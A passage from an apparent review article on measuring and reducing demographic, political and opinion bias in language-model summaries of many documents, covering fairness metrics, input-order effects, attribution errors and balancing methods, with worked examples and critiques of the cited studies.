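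Suppose women wrote 60% of a source and men wrote 40%. If the women's share of the summary is 45%, it is below the required 48%, so the summary is unfair. The women's shortfall is 15 points and the men have none, which averages to a UER of 7.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues' 80% rule is more lenient than the employment rule that Dash and colleagues used. It compares each group's share of the summary with its share of the source, while the employment rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the group that did best. LexRank's Claritin summary passes Zhang and colleagues' rule because men's 32% share of the summary is 84% of their 38% share of the source, but it fails the employment rule. An auditor who reports an "80% rule" should say which one.

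### Results on six collections

Zhang and colleagues combined six existing collections into a benchmark, PerspectiveSumm. Only the Claritin collection groups writers by a demographic characteristic. The other five group them by political side, expressed opinion or individual speaker. The table gives GPT-4's BUR for each matching method.

| Collection | Groups | Word matching | BERTScore | BARTScore | Average |
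|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin tweets | 2 genders | 51% | 70% | 78% | 66% |
| US election tweets | 3 political positions | 66% | 79% | 95% | 80% |
| Yelp reviews | 3 sentiments | 20% | 37% | 61% | 39% |
| Amazon reviews | 5 star ratings | 60% | 72% | 92% | 75% |
| Supreme Court arguments | 3–10 speakers | 95% | 95% | 100% | 97% |
| Public debates | 2–10 speakers | 79% | 89% | 95% | 88% |

The matching method affects BUR more than the model does. On the Claritin tweets, eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4, each had an average BUR between 62% and 68%, while GPT-4's score ranged from 51% to 78% depending on the method. The ninth model, Claude Instant, summarised only full-length court and debate transcripts, and at least 99% of its summaries were unfair by word matching.

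The rows of the table are hard to compare with each other because the scores depend on the number of groups. A summary is unfair if even one group falls short, so more groups mean more chances to fail. Someone who spoke 2% of the words in a court hearing must get at least 1.6% of the summary, which may be less than a sentence. But more groups can also lower the UER. If one group loses 10 points, the UER is 5 points with two groups but only 1 with ten.

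Newer models had similar problems. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and three other models on political tweets and product reviews. With a plain prompt and matching by BARTScore, all five had a BUR between 55% and 58%.

Zhang and colleagues also scored summaries written by people and concluded that they were even less fair than GPT-3.5's. By word matching, 68% of the human-written Yelp summaries were unfair, compared with 21% of GPT-3.5's. For Amazon the figures were 95% and 68%. But by BARTScore, the method they had checked against human annotations, a slightly smaller share of the human-written summaries were unfair (56% against 64% for Yelp, and 92% against 93% for Amazon), although the average shortfall was still larger in the human-written Yelp summaries. It is therefore unclear whether people or GPT-3.5 represented reviewers more fairly.

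Human judges could not settle which model was fairest either. When annotators attributed the statements in Claritin summaries one by one, 59% of the summaries by text-davinci-003 were unfair, compared with 82% of those by gpt-3.5-turbo. The order reversed when they rated each summary's fairness as a whole, with 52% unfair for text-davinci-003 and 45% for gpt-3.5-turbo. With about 20 summaries per model, either difference could be due to chance.

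### Simple remedies

Zhang and colleagues tried three changes to how they used GPT-3.5 and measured the effects by word matching on the Claritin tweets. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, so that the model chose less likely words more often, reduced both the BUR and the UER, but human ratings of coherence fell from 4.3 to 3.7 out of 5. Asking for three sentences gave fairer summaries than asking for one or five, or not specifying a length.

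The third change was to tell the model what share of the tweets each gender had written and ask it to keep those shares. This lowered the BUR from 51.1% to 47.5% on Claritin and from 72.7% to 67.0% in a similar test on the election tweets, but made almost no difference on Yelp. On Claritin, the remaining shortfalls also fell more heavily on one gender than before. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the instruction helped slightly on Claritin but raised the BUR on the election tweets from 60% to 68%. The gains were small, and the method requires the user to know every writer's group.

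### Covering each post

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, argue that proportional shares are the wrong target because people repeat each other. If forty reviewers praise a hotel's view, one sentence can represent them all. Giving them a proportional share of the summary would repeat that point and leave out others.

Their measure, Equal Coverage, is based on how much of the summary each post supports. GPT-3.5 first splits the summary into single-fact statements, and the researchers remove near-duplicates. An entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another, then compares every post with every statement. It compares long posts in chunks of up to 100 words and keeps the highest probability. A post's coverage is its average probability over all the statements. With K groups, the formula is:

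Equal Coverage = (1 ÷ K) · Σ_k | average coverage of all posts − average coverage of group k's posts |

A score of zero means that the average post from every group has the same coverage, regardless of how many posts each group wrote.

The two approaches can give completely different results. Suppose a council asks residents about closing a street to cars, and receives 60 posts from group A and 30 from group B, all the same length. Group A makes four points: cleaner air, less noise, safer cycling and more room for cafés. Each post contains two of these points, and each point appears in 30 posts. Group B raises five concerns: bus stops, disabled parking, taxis, deliveries and the walk to the clinic. Each post contains one concern, and each concern appears in six posts.

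Summary 1 contains all four of A's points and two of B's five concerns, while Summary 2 contains two of A's points and all five of B's concerns. Each point or concern is one statement, and the calculation assumes the entailment model makes no mistakes.

| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements from A and B | 67% and 33% | 29% and 71% |
| Proportional to the posts (67% and 33%)? | Yes | No |
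| Average coverage of A's posts | 2 of 6 statements, or 0.333 | 1 of 7 statements, or 0.143 |
| Average coverage of B's posts | 0.4 of 6 statements, or 0.067 | 1 of 7 statements, or 0.143 |
| Equal Coverage score | 0.133 | 0 |
| Distinct points included, A and B | 100% and 40% | 50% and 100% |

For Summary 1, the average coverage of all 90 posts is (60 × 0.333 + 30 × 0.067) ÷ 90 = 0.244. Groups A and B differ from it by 0.089 and 0.178, an average of 0.133. Neither summary gives the groups equal shares of the statements. Summary 1 is exactly proportional, but the average post from group A has five times the coverage of the average post from group B. Summary 2 has perfect Equal Coverage, but it fails the 80% rule because group A wrote two-thirds of the posts but gets only 29% of the statements.

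If the council wants to know what problems to solve before closing the street, Summary 2 is more useful. If it wants to know how popular the closure is, Summary 2 could mislead it, unless the text adds that most posts were in favour. Li and colleagues point out that modern summaries can use words like "most" and "a few" to show how common a view is, but neither approach checks whether those words are accurate.

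Li and colleagues tested the measures on 25 sets of Amazon reviews for which the two approaches disagreed about GPT-3.5's summary. Human judgements were closer to Equal Coverage in 17 cases and to proportional representation in 8. But Li and colleagues had told the annotators to call a summary fair if it mentioned similar proportions of the distinct positive and negative opinions. This definition favours a measure that ignores repetition, so the test doesn't show what readers would consider fair without it. It also differs from Equal Coverage. An annotator applying the definition would call Summary 2 unfair to group A, as the last row of the table shows.

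Equal Coverage also gives a summary a perfect score if no post supports anything in it, because every group's coverage is then zero. When coverage is low for all groups, it can differ only slightly between them. This may explain why sentences picked at random from the sources scored at least as well as all 13 language models in the study on all five of its collections. An auditor should therefore report average coverage as well as the differences between groups.

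### Small skews across many summaries

Suppose two summarisers each process 300 sets of reviews, and in every summary the coverage of negative and positive reviews differs by 0.02. One summariser always favours the negative reviews, while the other favours each side at random about half the time. Their average Equal Coverage scores are the same. A gap of 0.02 might not matter in a single summary, but over the whole collection the first summariser's gap is still 0.02, while the second's typically shrinks to about 0.02 ÷ √300, or 0.001. Someone who relied on the first to compare many products would consistently get too negative a picture.

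Coverage Parity is designed to detect this. For each post, it takes the difference between the post's coverage and the average for its set, keeping the sign. It then averages these differences over all the posts by each group in the whole collection:

Coverage Parity = (1 ÷ K) · Σ_k | average signed difference for group k's posts |

On Amazon reviews, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B had similar Equal Coverage scores (0.079 and 0.074), but GPT-4's Coverage Parity score was higher (0.020 versus 0.008), so its summaries skewed in the same direction more often.

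All 13 models gave negative Amazon reviews the most coverage. With political tweets, all of them favoured left-leaning posts and gave centrist ones the least coverage. With news articles, however, every model gave left-leaning sources the least coverage. An auditor can't assume that a summariser will favour the same side in other texts as it does in tweets.

A model can also get a good Coverage Parity score when it has two opposite biases that offset each other. Llama 2 70B gave negative reviews 0.023 more coverage than average when they were the majority in a set, and 0.049 less when most reviews were positive. It favoured the majority both times, but the two skews partly cancelled out in the score. Li and colleagues therefore balanced their collections so that each group was the majority equally often. Calculating the score separately for each kind of set is also worthwhile, because a bias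 towards majorities is a serious fault in a consultation. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, later trained models to do better on both measures.

### Minorities of opinion

Organisers of a consultation may not know which demographic groups the writers belong to, or may care more about unusual opinions than about demographics. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) scored how well summaries represented each reply, from 0 to 1. The researchers collected 1,000 replies from people in the US on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They also asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans.

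Every model represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers then used embeddings to find replies that were unlike the others in content. For most models, these replies also scored lower, by 0.03 on average for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers split the replies at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap fell to 0.001 or 0.002, which rules out group size as the explanation.

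The two minorities overlapped by less than 10%. One person linked tariffs to conversations about race but did not feel in the minority, while some people who felt in the minority wrote fairly common replies. An auditor who reports that "minority views" are missing therefore has to say how they identified those views.

### Errors in attribution

All these measures depend on software that links parts of a summary to the people who wrote the source, and mistakes in those links can look like bias.

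Similarity measures can miss when a summary credits an opinion to the wrong speaker. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, invented a debate in which John supports spending more on doughnuts and Paul calls it a waste of money. A summary that swapped their opinions had a BERTScore of 0.72, while an accurate paraphrase had 0.62. The researchers propose using a language model to extract what the summary attributes to each speaker, then comparing that with the speaker's own words. With this method, the swapped version scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56, so the ranking was correct but the gap was small. In a check of 30 speakers, human experts judged the extractions 96% accurate. The method only works if the summary names its speakers, which summaries of reviews and posts rarely do.

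Entailment models avoid some of these problems, but they miss some links between summaries and their sources. The one that Li and colleagues used traced 88% of GPT-3.5's statements to a source and 79% of Llama 2 7B's. The remaining statements may be hallucinations, or the model may have missed their sources. Li and colleagues could not measure the model's accuracy on tweets and reviews because they knew of no suitable test data. When they repeated the analysis with two other entailment models, most of the rankings of summarisers were similar. For Coverage Parity on political tweets, however, the correlations between the original ranking and the two new ones were −0.13 and 0.01, so that ranking depends more on the entailment model than on the summarisers.

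Some researchers instead use a classifier to label the political position of the summary's text. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) did this for summaries of news from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. They used the classifier's confidence in each label to estimate that side's share of the summary. But 80% confidence that a summary leans left doesn't mean that 80% of its content does. The source labels are also approximate, because every article gets its publisher's rating. Classifying a summary by the source writers' gender or race would usually be impossible, because a sentence such as "Claritin helps with allergies" indicates neither.

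The labels also leave out some writers. Dash and colleagues collected 3,982 distinct MeToo tweets, but kept only the 488 whose writers all three annotators could confidently identify as men or women. People with ambiguous names or anonymous accounts may have said different things about the movement.

Like a biased judge, an entailment model can create a false disparity. Suppose a summary's true coverage is 0.30 for both groups A and B, but the entailment model detects 90% of the links to group A's posts and only 70% of those to group B's, perhaps because group B writes in dialect or uses more irony. Measured coverage would be 0.27 for group A and 0.21 for group B. With 60 posts from A and 30 from B, the Equal Coverage score would be 0.03 instead of zero. That error is larger than the 0.02 difference between the best and worst of the 13 models on Amazon reviews.

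Human checks of a sample from each group can reveal the error, as with a judge's scores, as long as they include pairs that the software did not link. If the software rarely links posts to statements they don't support, coverage can be corrected by dividing each group's measured figure by the share of true links that the software found. This gives 0.30 for both groups (0.27 ÷ 0.9 and 0.21 ÷ 0.7).

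## Why some groups' views drop out of summaries

A group's views can drop out of a summary because of where its texts appear in the input, how unusual its opinions are, or which language its members speak. Some models may also be worse than others at representing everyone. The studies of these causes used different texts and measures, and their findings on input order appear to conflict.

### Tweets grouped by dialect

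A program that summarises many texts usually joins them into one long input. If the model draws mainly on the beginning, the group whose texts come first has an advantage. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) tested this with DivSumm, a collection of tweets in three varieties of English, in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*.

The DivSumm dataset has 90 tweets on each of 25 topics, such as the Grammys and the NBA, with 30 each in African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. Olabisi, Hudson and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Dialect Diversity in Multi-document Summaries*, took the dialect labels from a model that infers dialect with the help of census data. They kept a tweet only if it scored above 0.7 for one dialect and below 0.3 for the others. The labels describe a tweet's language and are not reliable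 evidence of the writer's race.

Ten volunteers who did not know the study was about dialect also summarised the tweets. When they picked five tweets per topic, each dialect's average share was between 29.5% and 37.4%, so they represented the three groups fairly evenly.

Olabisi and Agrawal had seven models write five-sentence summaries of the same tweets, once with the tweets shuffled and three times with them grouped by dialect. Each dialect came first, second and third once across the three grouped orders. The researchers then measured how similar in meaning each summary was to each group's tweets. Their fairness gap is the highest of the three similarities minus the lowest. The averages in this table, calculated here from their results, show the effect of a group's place in the order.

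| Model | Similarity to first group | To second group | To third group | Average gap, grouped | Gap, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| BART | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| LED | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| T5 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| PEGASUS | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
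| Claude 3 Opus | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A group whose text came first in the input had a large advantage in summaries by PRIMERA, BART and LED, and a smaller one in those by T5, GPT-3.5 and PEGASUS. Coming second was no better than coming third. Quality scores did not reflect these differences. BART's ROUGE-L, for example, was 0.14 or 0.15 in every order.

When the tweets were shuffled, the summaries overlapped no more with early tweets than with later ones. Olabisi and Agrawal infer that models favour early text only when neighbouring texts use similar language. Grouping the tweets by something unrelated to dialect would test this, but the study did not do so.

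Claude 3 Opus's summaries were most similar to the White-aligned tweets and least similar to the African-American ones in every input order. The gap barely changed, so input order can't be the reason for it. As with the life stories, the model may have used less of what the African-American writers said, or the measure may give higher scores to texts that resemble the model's standard English.

### Why a later study found no order effect

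In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, a study of political news, Huang and colleagues found no significant effect of input order in 195 tests. They collected 742 articles about 181 events, each covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning publisher. Thirteen models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarised each event with the articles in random order, and again with a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first. The researchers compared each of these three orders with the random order on five measures.

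Low statistical power doesn't explain the conflict. With 181 events, a single test had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The average difference across the 195 tests was 0.06, no more than chance would produce. Olabisi and Agrawal had only 25 topics and reported no significance tests, but the summaries were most similar to the group that came first in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and grouped order, compared with about seven expected by chance.

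The measures are a better explanation, because none of Huang and colleagues' five compares the summary with the article that came first. They are:

- the share of sentences with a neutral tone
- the gap between the most and least common political leaning among the summary's sentences
- the distance between the political mix of the summary and that of the source
- the share of people, places and organisations in the source that the summary mentions
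- how far the summary changes the sentiment towards the most prominent of them

Suppose 60% of a summary's sentences lean right, 30% lean left and 10% are centrist when a right-leaning article comes first. When a left-leaning article comes first, the left and right figures swap. The gap is 50 points both times, so the second measure would show no order effect, although the summary leans towards whichever article comes first. The third measure has the same weakness. In the dialect study, the gap was close to zero for most models when the tweets were shuffled, so favouring any group increased it. In the news study, the average gap was already between 48 and 61 points, and a shift in which group was favoured could leave it unchanged.

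*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) used a measure that can detect such a shift. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. It summarised each set in all six possible orders. Ma used BERTScore to compare every summary with each of its three articles. An article's score was 0.02 to 0.04 higher when it came first than when it came second or third. As in the dialect study, second and third place did not differ.

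ROUGE-L and SummaC, a program that checks whether a source supports a summary's statements, showed no significant effect. Ma suggests that the model adopts the first article's vocabulary and line of argument, which these two scores would largely miss. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. It is also hard to say what a BERTScore difference of 0.03 would mean to a reader.

The task probably matters too. Olabisi and Agrawal moved blocks of 30 tweets, whereas Huang and colleagues changed which of about four articles came first. The articles all reported the same event, so they shared much of their content.

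Differences between generations of models explain only part of the conflict. The effect in the dialect study was largest in small models fine-tuned for summarisation. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces the preference for the start and end of an input to the tasks a model is trained on, and also found that more complex models show less of it. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer than some of the models in the news study and still favoured the first article. Six models in later work by Agrawal's research group also recalled about twice as much from the first quarter of a text as from the last, according to Portland State University.

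In contrast, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent relationship between where a reply appeared in the input and how well the summary represented it. The study used GPT-5 mini and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to summarise up to 1,000 replies to a public consultation. Repetition could explain the result. If a late reply makes the same point as an early one, a summary that includes that point represents both, even if the model made little use of the late reply.

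Huang and colleagues conclude that position bias is no longer a severe problem in news summaries. Their results are good evidence that input order has little effect on how neutral or lopsided a summary is, but they don't show that each side gets the same share of the summary whichever article comes first.

### Speaking order in the European Parliament

Repetition can't hide an omission in the same way in a debate summary, because a good summary has to report who said what. Cunningham and colleagues tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. In a revised version of their study, they used the attribution method described earlier to measure how speaking order, party and language affect each speaker's representation.

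To score each speaker, the researchers used a separate model, Qwen3, to extract what the summary contains about that speaker, then computed the BERTScore between that extract and the original speech. A speaker left out of the summary scores zero. When the researchers repeated the extraction with three other models, the scores from every pair of models correlated at 0.74 or higher, so the results don't depend much on the choice of Qwen3.

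The researchers first had each model summarise the whole debate in one step, then tried two hierarchical methods, which divide the task into stages. In the one-level version, the model summarises each speech under fixed headings, such as issue, position, argument and proposal, and combines these short summaries into one. The two-level version adds a middle stage, in which the model writes one summary for each heading, covering all the speeches.

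The table gives a speaker's expected score at the start, middle and end of a debate, calculated here from the study's regression coefficients.

| Model | One step: start | Middle | End | Two-level: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
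| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In one-step summaries, the two Claude models represented early speakers much better than everyone else. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last speakers and left out many of those in the middle entirely. GPT-5 favoured early speakers only slightly. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on these patterns.

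The two-level method made representation more even in all five models. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap between the scores for the start and the middle of the debate fell from 0.28 to 0.12, partly because the first speakers' score fell but mostly because the middle's score rose.

Cunningham and colleagues' coefficients support their claim that hierarchical summarisation consistently solves the problem, but only for the two-level version. The one-level version did not significantly reduce the order effect in either Claude model, and it increased the effect in the two smallest models. With Phi-4, the expected score for the last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while the score for the middle stayed at 0.08. Sorting the content by theme therefore seems to matter more than summarising each speech separately. Earlier research cited in the study found that hierarchical methods improved summaries of scientific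 papers, which have a fixed structure, but worsened summaries of other texts.

Speaking order creates a disparity between groups only if the groups tend to speak at different times. If a chamber always calls its smaller parties in the middle of a debate, a model that underrepresents the middle will underrepresent those parties, whatever they say.

### Party and language

To separate the effect of party from that of speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues estimated each party group's score for a speech in the middle of a debate. The Claude models represented left-of-centre parties better than others. Phi-4's hierarchical summaries showed the same pattern, but its one-step summaries left out too many speakers to show any difference between parties.

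BERTScore's recall and precision suggest how this happens. The researchers treat low recall as inclusion bias, because much of the speech is missing from the summary, and low precision as hallucination bias, because the summary attributes things to the speaker that the speech doesn't support. Summaries of left-of-centre parties' speeches had higher recall, so the researchers conclude that the bias consists mainly of leaving out more of what other parties said.

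The scoring rule makes this conclusion more likely. If a summary contained nothing about a speaker, the researchers set recall to 0 and precision to 1, because an empty extract makes no false claims. A party whose members are often left out therefore gets a high precision score, which could hide errors about the members who are included. Comparing precision only among speakers who appear in the summary would avoid this.

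The regression also didn't adjust for the length or topic of the speeches. If left-of-centre members gave shorter speeches, or speeches with clearer proposals, even a neutral summariser could score higher on them. Summarising the same speech twice, with only the named party changed, would be a stronger test of partisan bias.

Members of the European Parliament speak many languages, so the researchers summarised each debate twice, once from the original multilingual transcript and once from the official English translation. They used the number of Wikipedia articles in each language to estimate roughly how much of that language the models had seen in training. Speakers of languages with fewer articles had lower scores, although language mattered less than speaking order.

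The researchers expected the official translations to remove this penalty, but it remained. The summariser received only English text, so it could not have penalised a speech for being in Estonian, for example. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations lost information, partly because the Parliament often translates through a third language. The penalty could also come from the measure, which compares an English extract with the speech in its original language using a multilingual embedding model that may be worse at less common languages. Comparing the extract with the official English translation instead would help show how much of the penalty comes from the measure.

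### Unusual opinions

A summary has little space, so it can easily leave out a point that only one person makes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports lower scores for unusual replies, which is consistent with this explanation, but how to interpret those scores depends on how the researchers identified unusual replies.

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether tariffs help the economy, the method separates the replies' embeddings by the writer's stance. For open questions, it sorts them into eight topics. Within each of these sets, it compares every reply with its 20 nearest neighbours:

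LOF(reply) = average density around its neighbours ÷ density around the reply

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how closely other replies cluster around a given reply with how closely they cluster around its neighbours. A value well above 1 means the reply is more isolated than its neighbours. The researchers counted the most isolated 10% of replies as minority opinions.

Across ten questions with 300 replies each and summaries by 18 models, minority opinions scored 0.036 lower on average than other opinions. Randomly picked replies again showed almost no gap (0.001).

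A gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point on the 1 to 5 scale that people used to rate summaries. The scores come from a judge model that the researchers trained on those ratings. Because they also used comparisons between summaries, they stretched the scale to run from −1 to 7 before converting it to 0 to 1, which makes one rating point worth 0.125. The gap could mean that every writer with an unusual opinion would rate the summary slightly lower, or that about one in seven would rate it two points lower while the rest noticed no difference. The second would be more serious, but the average gap would be about the same in both cases.

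Some of the gap is unavoidable because the method selects replies that have little in common with the others, and any summary that concentrates on common points will represent those replies less well. One of them came from a person who used AI to help brew kombucha. Few readers would call a summary unfair for omitting that, but they might object if it left out a rare side effect of a medicine. Human-written summaries of the same replies would show how much of the gap a careful summariser could avoid.

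The judge may also be partly responsible. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, and it might miss an unusual opinion that the summary does include.

Because the method separates replies by stance first, it finds unusual reasons rather than unpopular positions. If 15% of people supported a policy and all gave the same reason, few of their replies would count as outliers, even if the summary left them all out. The self-described minorities discussed earlier are closer to the usual meaning of a minority view, and their gap on tariffs was larger, at up to 0.08.

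Neither kind of minority is a demographic group. The study didn't compare summaries by race, gender or age, and its results imply a demographic disparity only if some groups hold unusual opinions more often. Even then, the disparity could be small. Suppose that 20% of one group's replies are outliers, compared with 10% of everyone else's, and that outliers score 0.036 lower in both groups. The groups' average scores would then differ by 0.1 × 0.036, or about 0.004. Summaries could still omit something important to a group if its unusual replies describe a problem that only its members face.

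### Larger models

Huang and colleagues conclude from their news study that medium-sized models, not the largest ones, are usually the fairest. The table shows which size had the best average result on each of their measures.

| Measure | Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) | Llama 3 (1B to 70B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B to 72B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between political leanings | 12B | 1B | 72B |
| Distance from the source's political mix | 4B | 8B | 32B |
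| Neutral sentences | 12B | 8B | 72B |
| People, places and organisations mentioned | 12B | 8B | 7B and 32B |
| Sentiment towards them | 12B | 8B | 7B |

Medium-sized models did best on four of five measures in the Gemma and Llama families, but no size clearly did best among the Qwen models. Many of the differences are small. For example, Llama 8B's distance from the source's mix was 0.413 and Llama 70B's was 0.420. Llama 8B also wrote long summaries of around 400 words, which leaves more room to mention people and places.

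The two political measures often disagree. Within their model families, Gemma 12B and Qwen 72B had the smallest gaps between political leanings but the largest distances from the source's mix. This is odd because 75 of the 181 events had exactly one article from each side. For those events, equal shares and the source's shares are the same, so a summary close to one should be close to the other. Both measures depend on the same classifier, which labels single sentences for the first and the whole summary for the second. The disagreement suggests that at least one of these uses is unreliable, which weakens any conclusion about which model size is politically fairest.

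The same problem affects the study's most consistent result. When the sources contained equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, centrist content made up only 4% to 22% of the summaries from all 13 models. The models may have over-selected partisan content, as Huang and colleagues conclude, but the classifier may also rarely label a sentence as centrist, even in a centrist article. Running the classifier on the source articles would show what share to expect from a faithful summary.

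In the other studies, larger models mostly did better. GPT-5 represented speakers in the middle of a debate far better than the small Phi-4 and Gemma 3 models. In the deliberation study, average scores for Qwen3 models rose from 0.55 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.61 at 32 billion, then dropped slightly to 0.59 at 235 billion. But the gap between unusual opinions and the rest was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model in that study, so a larger model may represent everyone better without treating unusual opinions more equally.

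## Methods for reducing bias in summaries

Adapter tuning, simple changes to prompts and temperature, and two-level summaries of debates can each reduce bias in some cases. Other methods change the input texts, the instructions, the training, the model's internal activity or the finished summary.

Researchers often score a bias-reduction method with the same measure they designed it to improve, which makes success more likely. Most also measure only how much of a summary each group gets. None of the studies below tested whether a gap in average summary quality between demographic groups narrowed.

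### Selecting equal numbers of texts

One way to balance a summary is to choose equal numbers of texts from each group. In *Fair Summarization*, Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal (2024) tested two methods on DivSumm, the collection of tweets grouped by dialect. Both are extractive, so the summaries consist of whole tweets.

FairExtract works with two groups at a time:

1. A pretrained model turns each tweet into an embedding.
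2. The program divides the tweets into "fairlets", the smallest sets that have the required ratio of the two groups. For equal shares, a fairlet is one tweet from each group, and the program pairs tweets with similar meanings.
3. It chooses one tweet to represent each fairlet, and groups these representatives into clusters.
4. It takes the fairlet at the centre of each cluster and puts all its tweets in the summary.

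FairGPT gives GPT-3.5 the tweets with their group labels and asks for a summary with the same number of tweets from each group. GPT-3.5 sometimes copies only part of a tweet, so FairGPT finds the closest original. It prompts GPT-3.5 again if the summary has unequal numbers of tweets from the groups or if less than half of any sentence matches an original tweet.

Each method produced 75 six-tweet summaries from sets of 30 tweets per group. Balance is 1 minus the difference between the groups' shares of the summary. The other columns are automated quality scores that don't need a human-written reference, and higher is better for all.

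| Method | Balance | SUPERT | BARTScore | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 0.732 | 0.525 | −1.788 | 0.391 |
| Random tweets, equal numbers | 1.000 | 0.526 | −1.776 | 0.386 |
| FairExtract | 1.000 | 0.530 | −1.801 | 0.411 |
| GPT-3.5, no balancing | 0.698 | 0.668 | −0.642 | 0.434 |
| FairGPT | 1.000 | 0.644 | −0.821 | 0.418 |

Both methods guarantee perfect balance, so that column isn't evidence of success. FairExtract's quality scores are hardly better than picking equal numbers at random. FairGPT is much better than random selection, but slightly worse on all three quality scores shown than GPT-3.5 without balancing.

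Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues also average each quality score with the balance score, which puts FairGPT ahead, but this result depends on how much weight balance gets. For SUPERT, FairGPT leads only if balance gets at least a quarter of the weight, as calculated here from the published averages.

It is also unclear how much bias there was to remove. Picking six tweets at random from two groups of 30 gives an average balance of 0.70, and the programs that ignored dialect scored between 0.68 and 0.73. Their summaries were therefore about as unbalanced as random selections, although this score would not show whether a program always favoured the same group.

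For an abstractive summary, a developer could select a balanced set of tweets for a model to rewrite, but balanced input doesn't guarantee a balanced summary. After standard fine-tuning, for example, BART Large's summaries of evenly split tweets leaned strongly left. In a study of political news, Huang and colleagues compared results for balanced sets of articles with those for all sets. With balanced input, summaries mentioned more of the people, places and organisations in the source, and more than half of the models kept closer to its political mix. But most models had a larger gap between political leanings and changed the sentiment towards prominent names more. Selection also discards text. If ninety men and ten women review a drug, an equal selection can use at most ten of the men's reviews.

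### Sorting tweets by the gender they discuss

*EquiSumm* (Wanjari, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) balances tweets by whom they are about rather than who wrote them. It uses lists of gendered words and name-recognition software to label each tweet as about men, women, both or neither. If the label is uncertain, it assigns the tweet to the category with the most similar embeddings. It then selects the same number of tweets from each category, favouring those most similar to the others in that category, and joins them into an extractive summary.

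The researchers scored each summary by subtracting the male share of its gendered words from the female share. On 485 MeToo tweets, EquiSumm scored −0.050, close to an even split. Two standard methods scored 0.206 and 0.350, which means their summaries used more female words than male ones.

EquiSumm selects tweets by their gendered words, so a measure that counts gendered words was likely to favour it. Wanjari and colleagues don't report the score for the source tweets. If most of those tweets were about women, the standard methods may simply have reflected that. The researchers call the work preliminary and report no quality scores.

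Balancing how much of a summary is about each group can also overlook whose opinions it contains. One of their examples of a tweet about men says that men are suffering in the age of MeToo and biased laws. That tweet would count towards men's share whoever wrote it, and a summary could discuss women at length without including anything a woman said.

### Masking names and pronouns

A developer could replace names with placeholders and pronouns with "they" before a model summarises the text, then restore the originals in the summary. This should prevent errors that depend on a name, such as changing Jung Lee's nationality. It might also have prevented Gemma from leaving out women's medical conditions in the care records, where only the markers of gender differed.

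No one appears to have published a test of masking names and pronouns in the source text before summarising it. Steen and Markert masked them only in finished summaries, to measure bias, as did Huijzer and Chen. A matched-pair audit couldn't show whether masking the source works, because masking would make the two versions of the source identical and the method would always pass. A better test would mask real texts and check whether the summaries were still accurate.

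Removing names only from the summary is not enough to prevent bias. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) told four models to summarise CVs without identifying the applicant's gender. None of the summaries contained a surname or gendered pronoun, and 99.6% left out the first name, but the name still affected how some models judged the applicant.

A source text can reveal a person's group even when explicit mentions of it are masked. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied hospital discharge notes, of which only 4.3% mentioned race. They found a feature of a model's internal activity that was stronger for a random Black patient than for a random white patient 63% of the time in a small model and 72% in a larger one (chance would be 50%). The few explicit mentions may account for some of this. But the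 feature also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour, which a medical summary can't leave out.

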